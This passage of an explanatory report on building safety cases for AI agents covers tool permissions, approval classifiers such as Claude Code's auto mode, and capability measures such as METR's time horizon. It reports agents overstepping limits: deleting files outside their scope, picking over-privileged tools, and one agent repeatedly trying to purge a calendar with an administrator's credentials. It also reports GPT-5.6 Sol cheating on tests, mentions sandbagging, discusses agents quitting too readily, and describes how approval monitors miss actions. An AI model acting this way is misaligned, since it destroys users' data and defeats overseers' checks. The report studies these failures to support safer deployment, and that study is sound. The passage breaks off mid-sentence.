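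For the same reason, a safety case has to be based on tests that use the instructions the agent will actually receive. If the company tests its agent with a careful page of limits, and an administrator later types only "clear out the old customers", the test results may not apply to that request. The company could put the limits in the standing instructions, so that they apply whatever the administrator types, and test the agent with them in place.

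### Whether the scaffold changes competence as well

A change of scaffold would be a clean test of initiative only if the agent's competence stayed the same. In Qu and colleagues' first study the share of completed tasks hardly changed, but other researchers have found larger effects. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) compares three scaffolds with a very simple one on 58 chains of coding requests. None of the three raised any model's success rate. In seven of the twelve comparisons the difference could have been due to chance, but in the worst, GLM-5.3-Flash scored 29.3 points lower in Codex CLI than in the simple scaffold. The same model broke tests it was supposed to keep intact in 36 to 62% of chains with the three scaffolds, and in 26% with the simple one.

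*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) reports a smaller effect on success. Two models attempted 50 tasks in three scaffolds, and their success rates differed by no more than 8 points. But one arrangement used 40 times as much text per solved task as another, and the typical ways of failing depended on the scaffold, whichever model was running. An agent may therefore fail in quite different ways in two scaffolds with similar scores, and how an archiving agent fails matters much more than its average score.

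An operator who swaps scaffolds should assume that both initiative and competence may have changed, and test both again. The two may still vary independently, but making separate claims about them saves less work than it seems to, at least when the operator changes the scaffold rather than adding a sentence to the instructions.

Separate averages for success and overreach also don't show how often an agent completes its task without overreaching, which the operator needs to know. Say an agent completes 70% of its tasks and overreaches in 28% of its runs. If it completed the task every time it overreached, only 42% of runs were successful and free of overreach. If it failed every time it overreached, the figure is 70%. Qu and colleagues recorded both outcomes for each run but reported them as separate rates. OpenAI comes closer with a combined score, which gives credit only when a model finishes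 a difficult task without overwriting work it should have left alone. On that score, GPT-5.6 Sol matched GPT-5.5, although it was slightly worse at avoiding overwrites.

Even a combined score can't distinguish an agent that oversteps from one that blunders. In its full-access mode, GPT-5.6 wiped some users' home folders after mishandling the name of a temporary folder. According to The Decoder, OpenAI called this an honest mistake. A rule that counts deleted files would treat it the same as a deletion the model knew nobody had asked for.

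None of these studies systematically recorded what the agent thought each file was before it acted. Suppose Sonnet 4.6 deletes a password file in Claude Code but leaves the same file alone in OpenHands. It may have identified the file correctly both times and held back only in OpenHands, which would be a change in initiative alone. Or OpenHands may have led it to open the file first and so judge better, which would be a change in competence that looks like restraint. A tester could distinguish these explanations by keeping the model and the scaffold fixed, changing one sentence about when to ask, and having the agent state what each file is for before it does anything.

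## What tool permissions and approval prompts restrain in practice

An operator can restrict an agent from outside without knowing why it holds back in one scaffold and oversteps in another. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in the security nonprofit OWASP's list of risks for language model applications, gives three root causes of damage by agents. An agent may have tools it doesn't need (excessive *functionality*), tools that can reach more than they should (excessive *permissions*), or the ability to take high-impact actions that nobody checks first (excessive *autonomy*).

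OWASP's example is an assistant that summarises a person's email. It only needs to read messages, but the developer chose an extension that can also send them. An attacker then uses an email to trick the assistant into searching the inbox for sensitive information and forwarding it. The developer could have prevented this by choosing an extension that only reads mail, using a read-only login to the mail service, or making the user press "send" on every message. The same three restrictions could be applied to the archiving agent.

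| OWASP's term for the excess | Restriction | Example for the archiving agent | What it limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Remove a tool | It has no command for deleting a whole table | Latitude |
| Permissions | Narrow what a tool may touch | Its account can delete rows only in the customer tables | Latitude |
| Autonomy | Require approval | An administrator confirms each deletion | Latitude, and the effects of initiative |

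The first two restrictions prevent the agent from deleting the table, however ready it is to do so, provided it can't find another route. An approval step requires permission that the agent might not have asked for. It doesn't make the agent less inclined to act, so if the administrator later turns the step off, the agent may start deleting without asking.

None of these restrictions makes the agent more competent. An agent that mistakes the undocumented table for a leftover will make the same mistake after it loses permission to delete tables. Narrow permissions reduce the number of decisions the agent makes, and approval prompts leave a decision to someone else, who then has to judge the table correctly. A restriction can also make the agent's judgement worse, for example by blocking access to the files that explain what the table is for.

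### How narrow permissions can be

Security engineers recommend *least privilege*, which means giving a program only the access its task requires. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies this to agents at five levels: which tools the agent can see, whether the current step needs a tool, which object or amount the command names, how much data the tool returns, and how much authority a sub-agent receives. Developers often apply it only at the first level. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) reports an audit of agent frameworks that control which tools an agent has but, by default, do not authorise each use of them.

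Even a careful administrator may not find one correct set of permissions. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) points out that an agent with varied tasks needs different access for each, so a fixed set that covers them all will often exceed what any one task requires. A single task may also have several minimal sets. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) found this for about 30 to 33% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's online services, and for 3.2% of tasks on Google's. The archiving agent, for instance, might learn about the lawsuit through access to either the legal files or the administrators' email. Neither permission includes the other, so somebody has to decide which is less dangerous.

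An agent may also stay within its permissions but use more power than it needs. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models 544 tasks with six tools each. All six tools could do the job, but three had broader powers, such as writing directly to a database and bypassing its checks. The three ordinary tools could return temporary errors. Six of the models chose a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones in more than 30% of tasks. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool first 5 times, after trying one ordinary tool 13 times, and after trying two 35 times.

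Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, repeated the test with labels showing how much power each tool had. For Qwen3.5-397B, the labels halved the rate of premature escalation, from 38.4% to 19.1%. But the model mostly just tried the other ordinary tools before turning to a powerful one, and the share of tasks it completed without any powerful tool rose only from 18.8% to 21.5%. That share reached 51.1% when the researchers also instructed the model to use the least power necessary and to retry failed tools first. The model still used a powerful tool in 39.3% of tasks, so Parkinson and colleagues regard labels as an addition to enforced limits, not a replacement.

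Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost never escalated, but it completed only 19.9% of the tasks. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, got three errors, and reported the failure, although every tool would have worked on a second try. An assessor who looked only at escalation would have praised the agent's restraint and missed that it didn't recover from temporary errors, which is a failure of competence.

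### What enforcement costs in completed tasks

Restrictions outside the model can be much more dependable, although they also stop some legitimate work. *AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a language for writing these restrictions as rules. Each rule names an event, a condition to check and a response. For example, before a robot pours water, a rule can check whether the target is on a list of things that may get wet, such as houseplants, and stop the robot if it isn't. This protects unfamiliar objects without anyone having to recognise them, but it also blocks harmless pouring onto anything missing from the list.

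In tests with a robot agent, the rules prevented every hazardous task in all ten categories, while the share of safe tasks completed fell only slightly, from 58.6% to 54.3%. But Wang and colleagues had written the rules by hand from descriptions of those same hazards. When a language model wrote the rules from a few examples, they caught 71% of the risky cases. The perfect result therefore shows that a program can enforce a rule somebody has thought of, but a safety case needs more evidence than that for situations nobody has tested.

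A loose restriction can also go unnoticed when there are few accidents, because the agent may never have tried the dangerous action. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by testing the restriction directly on actions the agent did not propose. In one task, a user asks an agent to raise a rent payment after reading the landlord's notice. The task requires changing the amount of payment 7, but an attacker wants the agent to redirect payment 6. Both actions use the same tool, so a rule that checks only the tool's name can't allow the first and block the second.

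They define leakage as the share of unnecessary actions that a restriction allows, weighted by harm:

leakage = Σ *w*(*c*) over unnecessary actions *c* that it allows ÷ Σ *w*(*c*) over all unnecessary actions offered.

The weight *w* is 1 for a harmless read and 27 for an irreversible action involving money or another person. A program that blocks nine needless reads and allows one needless payment has stopped nine actions out of ten, but its leakage is 27/36, or 75%.

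The table gives results for five systems when the model Sonnet-5 made or informed their decisions. Progent writes a list of permitted actions for each task and updates it as the agent works, while AC4A writes one policy at the start. CaMeL tracks where data came from. Permission Assistant predicts what the user would allow. Auto mode, a program in Anthropic's Claude Code, approves or blocks actions.

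| System | Leakage | Tasks completed without it | Tasks completed with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission Assistant | 8.1% | 85.6% | 74.2% |
| CaMeL | 9.0% | 86.6% | 64.9% |
| Progent | 10.3% | 87.6% | 87.6% |
| AC4A | 11.1% | 85.6% | 50.5% |
| Auto mode | 30.1% | 92.4% | 89.0% |

Progent and AC4A leaked almost equally, but Progent did not reduce task completion, while AC4A reduced it by 35 percentage points (46 with a smaller model). The differences in leakage among the first four are too small to rank them. Auto mode clearly leaked more, though Sharma and colleagues scored it on a smaller set of actions. They could confirm only 27% of the labels with the benchmark, so they had to use their own rules to label most of the actions as necessary or unnecessary.

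For comparison, a list based on the correct solution to each task specified every permitted detail. It leaked only 0.2% and let through 91% of the necessary actions. Tight restrictions therefore don't have to stop an agent from doing its work if somebody knows in advance what the task requires, but nobody knows that when the task involves an undocumented table.

### How much freedom people give agents

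Operators don't always use the restrictions they have. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, February 2026) analysed interactions with Claude Code and about a million tool calls from other companies' products. Claude Code typically worked for about 45 seconds without interruption. The longest stretches, at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat.

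As users gained experience, they also let Claude Code run with every action approved automatically more often, from about 20% of sessions among people with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40% among those with 750. Yet experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking every step to watching and stepping in when needed.

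The longest runs grew steadily across model releases. If better models alone had caused the growth, Anthropic would have expected a jump at each release. The freedom users give an agent can grow smoothly because it depends on many people's separate decisions. One user might turn off approval prompts after ten sessions and another after three hundred, and each may hand over larger jobs as they come to trust the agent. Anthropic also mentions continual product improvements as a possible explanation.

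That is moderate evidence for treating freedom to act separately from capability. Anthropic plotted a seven-day average, and users may adopt a new model gradually, so the effect of a release might not appear as a sharp jump. The length of a run also depends on the task and on how fast the model works. Approval settings measure freedom to act more directly, although people who stay for 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start.

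Claude Code also limited itself by stopping to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. The most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 11% of stops were to request approval. This is some evidence that the agent recognises difficulty, but Anthropic cautions that it may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

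In the data from other companies' products, 80% of tool calls came from agents with some apparent safeguard, and only 0.8% of actions seemed irreversible. Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic found that it tended to overestimate human involvement. If each action independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, the chance of at least one irreversible action in 100 would be 1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰, or about 55%. Irreversible actions probably cluster in certain jobs, such as emailing customers or deleting old records, so the average is a poor guide to how often the archiving agent's actions are irreversible.

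### A program that approves actions

Users accepted 93% of Claude Code's approval prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Auto mode is meant to make most of these decisions for them. It lets the agent read files and edit its own project without review, while a language model, called the classifier, checks riskier actions such as shell commands. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. A quick first check leans towards blocking, and a slower second check reconsiders any action the first one flagged.

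In March 2026, the full program wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. It missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions, or about nine. So few cases leave a wide margin of error. With *p* = 9/52, *n* = 52 and *z* = 1.96, Wilson's formula for a 95% interval,

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*),

gives 0.196 ± 0.102, or roughly 9 to 30%. The interval allows only for chance. Anthropic collected the 52 cases from sessions where an employee had refused an action or somebody had flagged it later, so it left out any overreach that nobody noticed. It also tuned the first check on the same cases, which may have made the result look better.

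In most of the mistaken approvals that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. For example, it treated a request to clean up some proposed code changes as permission to overwrite the project's history. An approval program also needs to be competent, and unfamiliar or vague requests test it in much the same way as they test the agent.

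### People compared with the program

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) compares auto mode directly with human reviewers. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 143 times (13.6%), while auto mode blocked the same commands 937 times (89%). The testers' rejection rate also fell during the session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

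Auto mode allowed 116 dangerous commands. The testers had stopped only 6 of these, so having them review what auto mode allowed would still have let 110 through. An approval prompt that people accept out of habit adds very little to a safety case, even if the scaffold enforces it carefully.

The setting was artificial, though. The testers worked in a special environment where they had no projects of their own to lose, and they knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. The commands were also clearly dangerous, which favors auto mode because its main weakness is judging unclear consent. Anthropic, which makes auto mode, commissioned the study. Simon Willison, a programmer who often writes about AI security, accepts that constant confirmation doesn't work. But Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, notes that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through,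 and asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims. He would rather not give agents access to harmful data and tools.

Anthropic found serious unintended harm in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. The data came from real use, but users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have had different habits and tasks. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode is now the default for Claude Code on every plan, so more approval decisions are automated.

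### One block for two kinds of fault

Anthropic distinguishes overeagerness, in much the sense already defined, from *honest mistakes*, where the agent misunderstands what its action will affect. It might delete a shared resource, for example, because it thinks the resource exists only for testing. (Anthropic also designed the program for agents that an attacker has hijacked and for models with goals of their own.)

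A block can stop both faults because it acts on the command, whatever led to it. If the archiving agent tries to delete the undocumented table, the block saves the table whether the agent knew it had no authority or mistook the table for its own temporary copy. The company still has to find out which it was, since the two faults need different repairs. Without a repair, the agent will keep running into the block, and its next mistake may involve an action the block doesn't cover.

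An outside test of approval programs helps show why the repairs differ. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on 128 tasks such as cancelling jobs and clearing out old files. In one task, a user asked for old experiment files to be removed without saying whose. Under the benchmark, the request covered only the user's own files, but the agent proposed deleting someone else's and the approval program allowed it. The programs approved 54% of such out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex.

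The test behind these rates was harsh, because 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor the tools' output. The programs could have blocked these actions only by treating everything the user hadn't mentioned as forbidden, though Anthropic says it instructs its classifier to do roughly that. When the researchers added the missing rule to the request, the programs missed only 8 to 26% of the same actions and blocked fewer legitimate ones.

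Yang, Zhou and colleagues also gave nine models more facts about the files or jobs in question. Without the rule, this made little difference, and the models still missed about 60% of the out-of-scope actions. With the rule, the extra facts cut misses from 9% to 1%. Facts about who owns a file help only if the program's instructions make ownership relevant. Switching to a stronger model from the same developer did not reduce misses in Codex or Qwen Code, so a company whose approval program keeps allowing the wrong deletions should first check whether the program's instructions include the rule.

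### When a permission counts as evidence

A safety case may state that an agent can't delete undocumented tables when the only thing stopping it is a sentence in its instructions. As the comparison of scaffolds showed, such instructions often work, but some models break them. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) compares written rules for coding agents with a gate that refuses forbidden requests. Without the gate, and with a file that gave no special warning, agents took forbidden actions in 4 of 60 runs. In one run with the gate, an agent tried seven times to purge a calendar, using credentials that included an administrator's from a backup file, and the gate refused every attempt. The numbers are too small to estimate how often agents do this, but in that run the written rules alone would not have protected the calendar.

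Permission settings can also make an agent look more restricted than it is. In June 2026, Anthropic found that 5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had allowed it to run any shell command. Another 43% had allowed it to run any program in a language such as Python, which is practically the same permission but might look much narrower in the settings. Broad rules like these don't apply in auto mode, but they take effect again when the user switches to another mode.

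OWASP recommends enforcing permissions in the system that receives the command, such as the database, rather than relying on a language model to decide what is allowed. *SudoBench* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents respect authorisation, similarly supports using software to enforce any refusal that a program can check. A program can check whether an account may delete tables, but the safety case still needs evidence about the agent's judgement on questions that are harder to check, such as whether "old customers" includes someone involved in a lawsuit.

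The company could support its claim about the archiving agent by logging in with the agent's account, trying to delete an undocumented table in a copy of the database, and recording the refusal. It would also have to show that the agent can't reach an account with more permissions, and repeat both tests after changing the model. If the company relies on an administrator's approval instead, it should test the administrator by occasionally slipping in a request to delete a table the company needs and seeing whether the administrator refuses.

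## What capability evaluations say about unfamiliar environments

Permissions and approval prompts can stop the archiving agent from deleting an undocumented table, but they don't make it better at working out what the table is for. The company would probably look for evidence of that ability first in capability evaluations, which AI developers publish with almost every new model. But many of these tests were designed to find out whether a model could do something dangerous if somebody helped it do its best.

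### From a harm to a test score

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how a test result of that kind can support a safety case. The template uses an inability argument, the type developers mostly relied on at the time. The argument is that a model is too weak to add much to the risk of cyberattacks.

The developer starts the argument by describing several *risk models*, which are ways someone could use the AI to cause harm. Each combines an attacker, a method and a target. In one, a person with no technical expertise uses the AI to find and exploit weaknesses in a country's critical infrastructure. The developer has to examine at least the risk models that require the least skill, because an AI that can't help with those probably can't help with harder ones.

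Nobody can test a model on a real power grid, so the developer next chooses *proxy tasks*. Goemans and colleagues suggest capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player must find a piece of text hidden in a target computer system. The developer also needs a threshold, ideally based on how well people of different skill levels do on the same exercises. The claim to be tested is that the AI can't raise the non-expert's performance to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice". Finally, the developer runs the tests and compares the results with the threshold.

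The argument is weakest in its choice of proxy tasks. These replace a claim about the world with one about a set of exercises, so the safety case must also show that the exercises are representative. Goemans and colleagues warn that a developer in a hurry to release a model has a reason to choose tasks the model does badly on. People in an experiment may also be less determined than real attackers, which makes the threshold uncertain.

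The template has no test for new kinds of attack. Instead, the developer watches for them after release, commits to revising the safety case, and prepares to take the model offline quickly. Goemans and colleagues admit that harm could occur before anyone could respond. The company with the archiving agent would have the same problem, since monitoring might reveal a wrong deletion only after the data was gone.

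### Why testers look for a model's best performance

An inability argument fails if the model can do more than it did in the test. Testers therefore work hard at *elicitation*, bringing out as much of a model's ability as they can. They try different prompts, add tools such as a web browser, build a scaffold, and sometimes train the model further on examples of the task. Goemans and colleagues recommend repeating this on a set of practice tasks until the model no longer fails for trivial reasons and more effort brings little improvement. They also discuss *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does badly, though they thought 2024 models were very unlikely to be capable of it.

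Tests that support a competence claim must avoid overestimating the agent, whereas an inability argument is weakened by underestimating it, so one test result can't be a cautious estimate for both. Suppose a tester tries the archiving agent in five scaffolds, keeps the best one, and rewrites the instructions until the agent stops making silly mistakes. The result shows what the agent can achieve with expert help, but the company will run it in one scaffold, with whatever instructions an administrator types.

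This is also why a result from one scaffold doesn't carry over to another. Zhu and Cai argue against crediting a benchmark score to the model alone, citing SWE-agent, an early coding agent whose designers wrote commands and feedback specially for a language model. Changing the scaffold might raise a model's performance past the threshold in an inability argument or lower it below the level that a competence claim requires.

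### What a time horizon measures

The best-known measure of what agents can do is the *time horizon* developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it works. Skilled people attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long their successful attempts take. An agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a person needs, which can be written

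*p*(*t*) = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where *t* is the human time and β determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h* the predicted chance is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. It measures the difficulty of the tasks in human hours. The agent itself usually works several times faster than a person, and the figure doesn't show how long anyone can safely leave it alone.

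A 50% horizon gives little information about how an agent behaves when it has to be right. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports leading models with 50% horizons of 16 hours or more and 80% horizons of 3 to 4 hours. If a model's horizons are 16 and 4 hours, β is 1, and the same curve gives a 99% horizon of 16/99 hours, or just under ten minutes. This figure extrapolates well beyond the success rates METR reports. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

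GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but its chance of success was not 50% on every task of that length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An operator could therefore rely on GPT-5 for some quite long jobs, but can't tell which ones from the horizon.

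METR published its latest measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information, GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task that leading models can manage doubles roughly every 3.6 months. METR's original data, released in March 2025, showed this length doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

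The trend in time horizons is better established than any one model's horizon. In January, METR (2026) had timed humans on only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated the human times for the rest. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons to include uncertainty in the human times. Doubling times changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would raise or lower each horizon by a factor of 2.3.

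The same proportional increase in an AI's time horizon can reflect different gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time people take. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AIs. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

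### What the time horizon leaves out

METR designs its tasks to be self-contained and well specified, with success criteria that a program can check. The archiving agent's job is much messier, because "inactive" has no precise definition and the most important fact is in a lawyer's files. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results were substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole than when it was checked automatically.

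The November update included more open-ended work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff judged useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares estimates based on METR's method with the companies' own records of internal work. At 80% success, the estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are rough because the companies measured different work in different ways, but they are consistent with METR's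 own finding about messy tasks.

These tests also don't penalize damage. Each of the six runs starts afresh, so an agent that wrecks its files halfway through gets the same mark as one that stops with the job undone. If the archiving agent failed in the first way, it would lose the customers' records rather than just leave work to finish tomorrow. And because every task is supposed to be possible and clearly described, the suite doesn't reward an agent for declining a task or asking for clarification. A company that picks the agent with the longest horizon could therefore get the one least inclined to stop.

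Cheating also makes completion scores harder to interpret. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than for any public model it had evaluated in the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others, it built exploits into its trial submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR said the measured horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated such runs. Counting them as successes gives an agent credit for breaking the rules, while counting them as failures makes an able agent look less able. A single completion score therefore mixes ability with readiness to go beyond what the task allows. METR believes the prompts in the scaffold can affect how often a model cheats, so the mixture may also vary between scaffolds.

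### Best performance and dependable performance

A company that intends to leave an agent running needs to know how often the agent succeeds without special help, and whether it will succeed again at the same task. Rabanser and colleagues tested repeatability by running every task five times under identical conditions. If *p* is the share of runs in which an agent succeeds at a task, its outcome consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)². An agent scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0.36 if it succeeds in four runs out of five.

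Consistency was low for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more ways of solving a problem, so its runs vary more. A capable agent might archive the right tables on Monday, then try a different approach on Tuesday that goes wrong.

Their tests of changed conditions come closer to unfamiliar situations. Most models did about as well when tools returned errors or fields had new names and formats, but some did noticeably worse when the request was reworded, for example from "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan". New names and formats are much less unfamiliar than a table of unknown purpose, but the results suggest that an administrator's wording deserves as much testing as the database's layout.

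The results on confidence are less encouraging. Recent models are better calibrated, but on GAIA, a benchmark of web research and work with files, their confidence ratings were not noticeably better at distinguishing successes from failures, and those of some of the newest models were worse. The researchers also asked for each agent's confidence only after it had finished, which is too late to prevent a deletion.

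One of their measures, which they call safety, covers both freedom to act and competence. On a customer-service benchmark, a language model checked for unauthorised changes to bookings, wrong refunds, missing identity checks and workarounds to company policy. A wrong refund is usually a mistake, while an unauthorised change may come from excessive initiative. The recent models broke fewer of these rules overall, but the combined score doesn't show whether they had become more careful or more accurate.

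#### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Even very capable models can be unreliable at easy tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, and those in each family differ slightly in wording, names or layout. Each of eighteen models answered every question six times.

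The strictest score is the chance that a model gets 16 answers all right, four for each of the four questions in a family. If *c* of a question's six answers are right, the chance that four drawn at random are all right is C(*c*, 4)/C(6, 4), where C counts the ways of choosing four. The family's score is the product of these chances for its four questions. A model with 23 of 24 answers right has an ordinary accuracy of 96% but scores 5/15, or one third, for that family.

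| Model | Right on a single try | All 16 answers right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The top five models were right 96 to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 86% on the strict score. If errors fell at random, GPT-6.2 Astra's accuracy of 97.8% would give it only about a 70% chance of getting 16 answers right. It did much better because its errors were concentrated in a few questions, which it got wrong almost every time.

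Among the twelve best models, most families with an error had just one troublesome question, and a model that failed one question was only slightly more likely to fail the other three. In one family about spatial relationships, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, but the models rarely failed the other three. If agents behave similarly, testing the archiving agent fifty times on one strange table would show how it treats that table but very little about how it would treat another. The company would learn more by testing it a few times on each of fifty different tables.

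There are good reasons not to apply these percentages directly to an agent. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model in a panel had got wrong, so the models would do better on easy questions in general. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images, which matters little to an agent that reads tables. The models also had no tools or scaffold. A single person got 91% of the original questions right, a lower score than the best models got on the whole set.

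Two smaller findings do bear on unfamiliar situations. In 8% of wrong answers, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise, and missed the changed detail. An agent could make the same kind of error with a table that looks like an old backup except for one extra column. The models also declined to give a definite answer in only 4% of the cases they got wrong. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of their wrong answers, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. But Kelly and colleagues didn't check how often the models hedged when they were right, so we can't tell whether the doubt was a useful warning.

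### Giving an agent permission to quit

A benchmark can test whether an agent recognises its limits only if it includes some tasks that the agent should not simply finish. ToolEmu has 144 tasks in which a harmless request leaves out something important. In one example, a user asks an agent to give Alice Smith access for a delivery without making clear which Alice Smith they mean. A language model simulates the tools, which include bank accounts, medical records and smart locks, and sets up the situation so that a careless agent is likely to do damage.

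*Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on these tasks with three sets of instructions. The first didn't mention quitting. The second added that the agent could stop at any time. The third said the agent *must* stop if it couldn't rule out harm, or if it needed more information or knowledge to act safely. A researcher who knew nothing about ToolEmu wrote the third set, so it wasn't tailored to the test. Another language model scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness.

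Allowing agents to quit raised safety by 0.17 on average. Telling them when they had to quit raised it by 0.40 and reduced helpfulness by only 0.03.

| Model | Safety without and with the duty to quit | Helpfulness without and with it | Tasks quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 | 12% |
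| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.78 → 0.81 | 0% |

The small average drop in helpfulness is a little misleading. The six proprietary models did most of the quitting, and their helpfulness fell by about 0.10 on average. The six open models, all but one of which rarely quit, became slightly more helpful on average. Most models also scored only about 1 out of 3 for helpfulness to begin with, so they often quit jobs they would have done badly anyway. Quitting would reduce helpfulness more for an agent that is good at its work.

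Even so, this is some of the clearest evidence that a model's restraint can change without retraining. Claude 4 Sonnet had no explicit option to quit until it was given a paragraph of instructions. It then quit nearly three-quarters of the tasks, and its safety score more than doubled.

With the strict instructions, Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-5 had similar safety scores, but GPT-5 quit far less often and was much more helpful. Most of Claude 4 Sonnet's safety came from quitting, whereas GPT-5 was already fairly safe before it was told to quit. If the company later removed those instructions to get more work done, it would lose much more safety with Claude 4 Sonnet, a difference that the safety scores alone don't show.

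The experiment doesn't show that the agents quit the right tasks. Every task in ToolEmu has something missing, so an agent that quit all of them would look very safe. Testing whether an agent can tell a dangerous gap from a harmless one would also require matching tasks with nothing missing, such as the same delivery request with Alice Smith's address included. An agent that quit those as well would be timid and no better at recognising its limits. The longer instructions might also have improved the agents' judgement by prompting them to think about consequences. Llama 3.1 8B never quit, and the experiment can't show whether it failed to notice the danger or noticed and carried on.

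### A test that would separate judgement from willingness

None of these tests measures competence in new settings separately from willingness to act. Kelly and colleagues come close to measuring judgement alone, since a wrong answer about coffee mugs has no consequences, but their models weren't acting as agents. Bonagiri and colleagues changed how willing agents were to act but didn't measure what the agents had understood. METR's time horizon and the tests of overeager action depend on both competence and willingness to act.

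A company could build a better test for its own agent, using a copy of the database with undocumented tables whose purpose the testers know. Half would be leftovers the agent may delete, and half would be tables the company needs. Some of each should resemble tables the developers used when they set up the agent, and others should be of kinds the developers never saw.

The testers would run the agent in the scaffold the company intends to use and save the complete state when it first reads about an unfamiliar table. They would then continue from two copies of that state. In one, they would ask the agent what the table is for and how sure it is. In the other, they would say nothing and record whether it deletes the table, leaves it alone or asks. They need separate copies because asking the agent questions could make it more careful. They would then repeat the test after changing one sentence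 in the instructions about when to ask.

Psychologists have a standard way of analysing results like these, called signal detection theory. Let *H* be the share of leftover tables that the agent deletes without asking, and *F* the share of needed tables that it deletes without asking. Two numbers then describe its behaviour:

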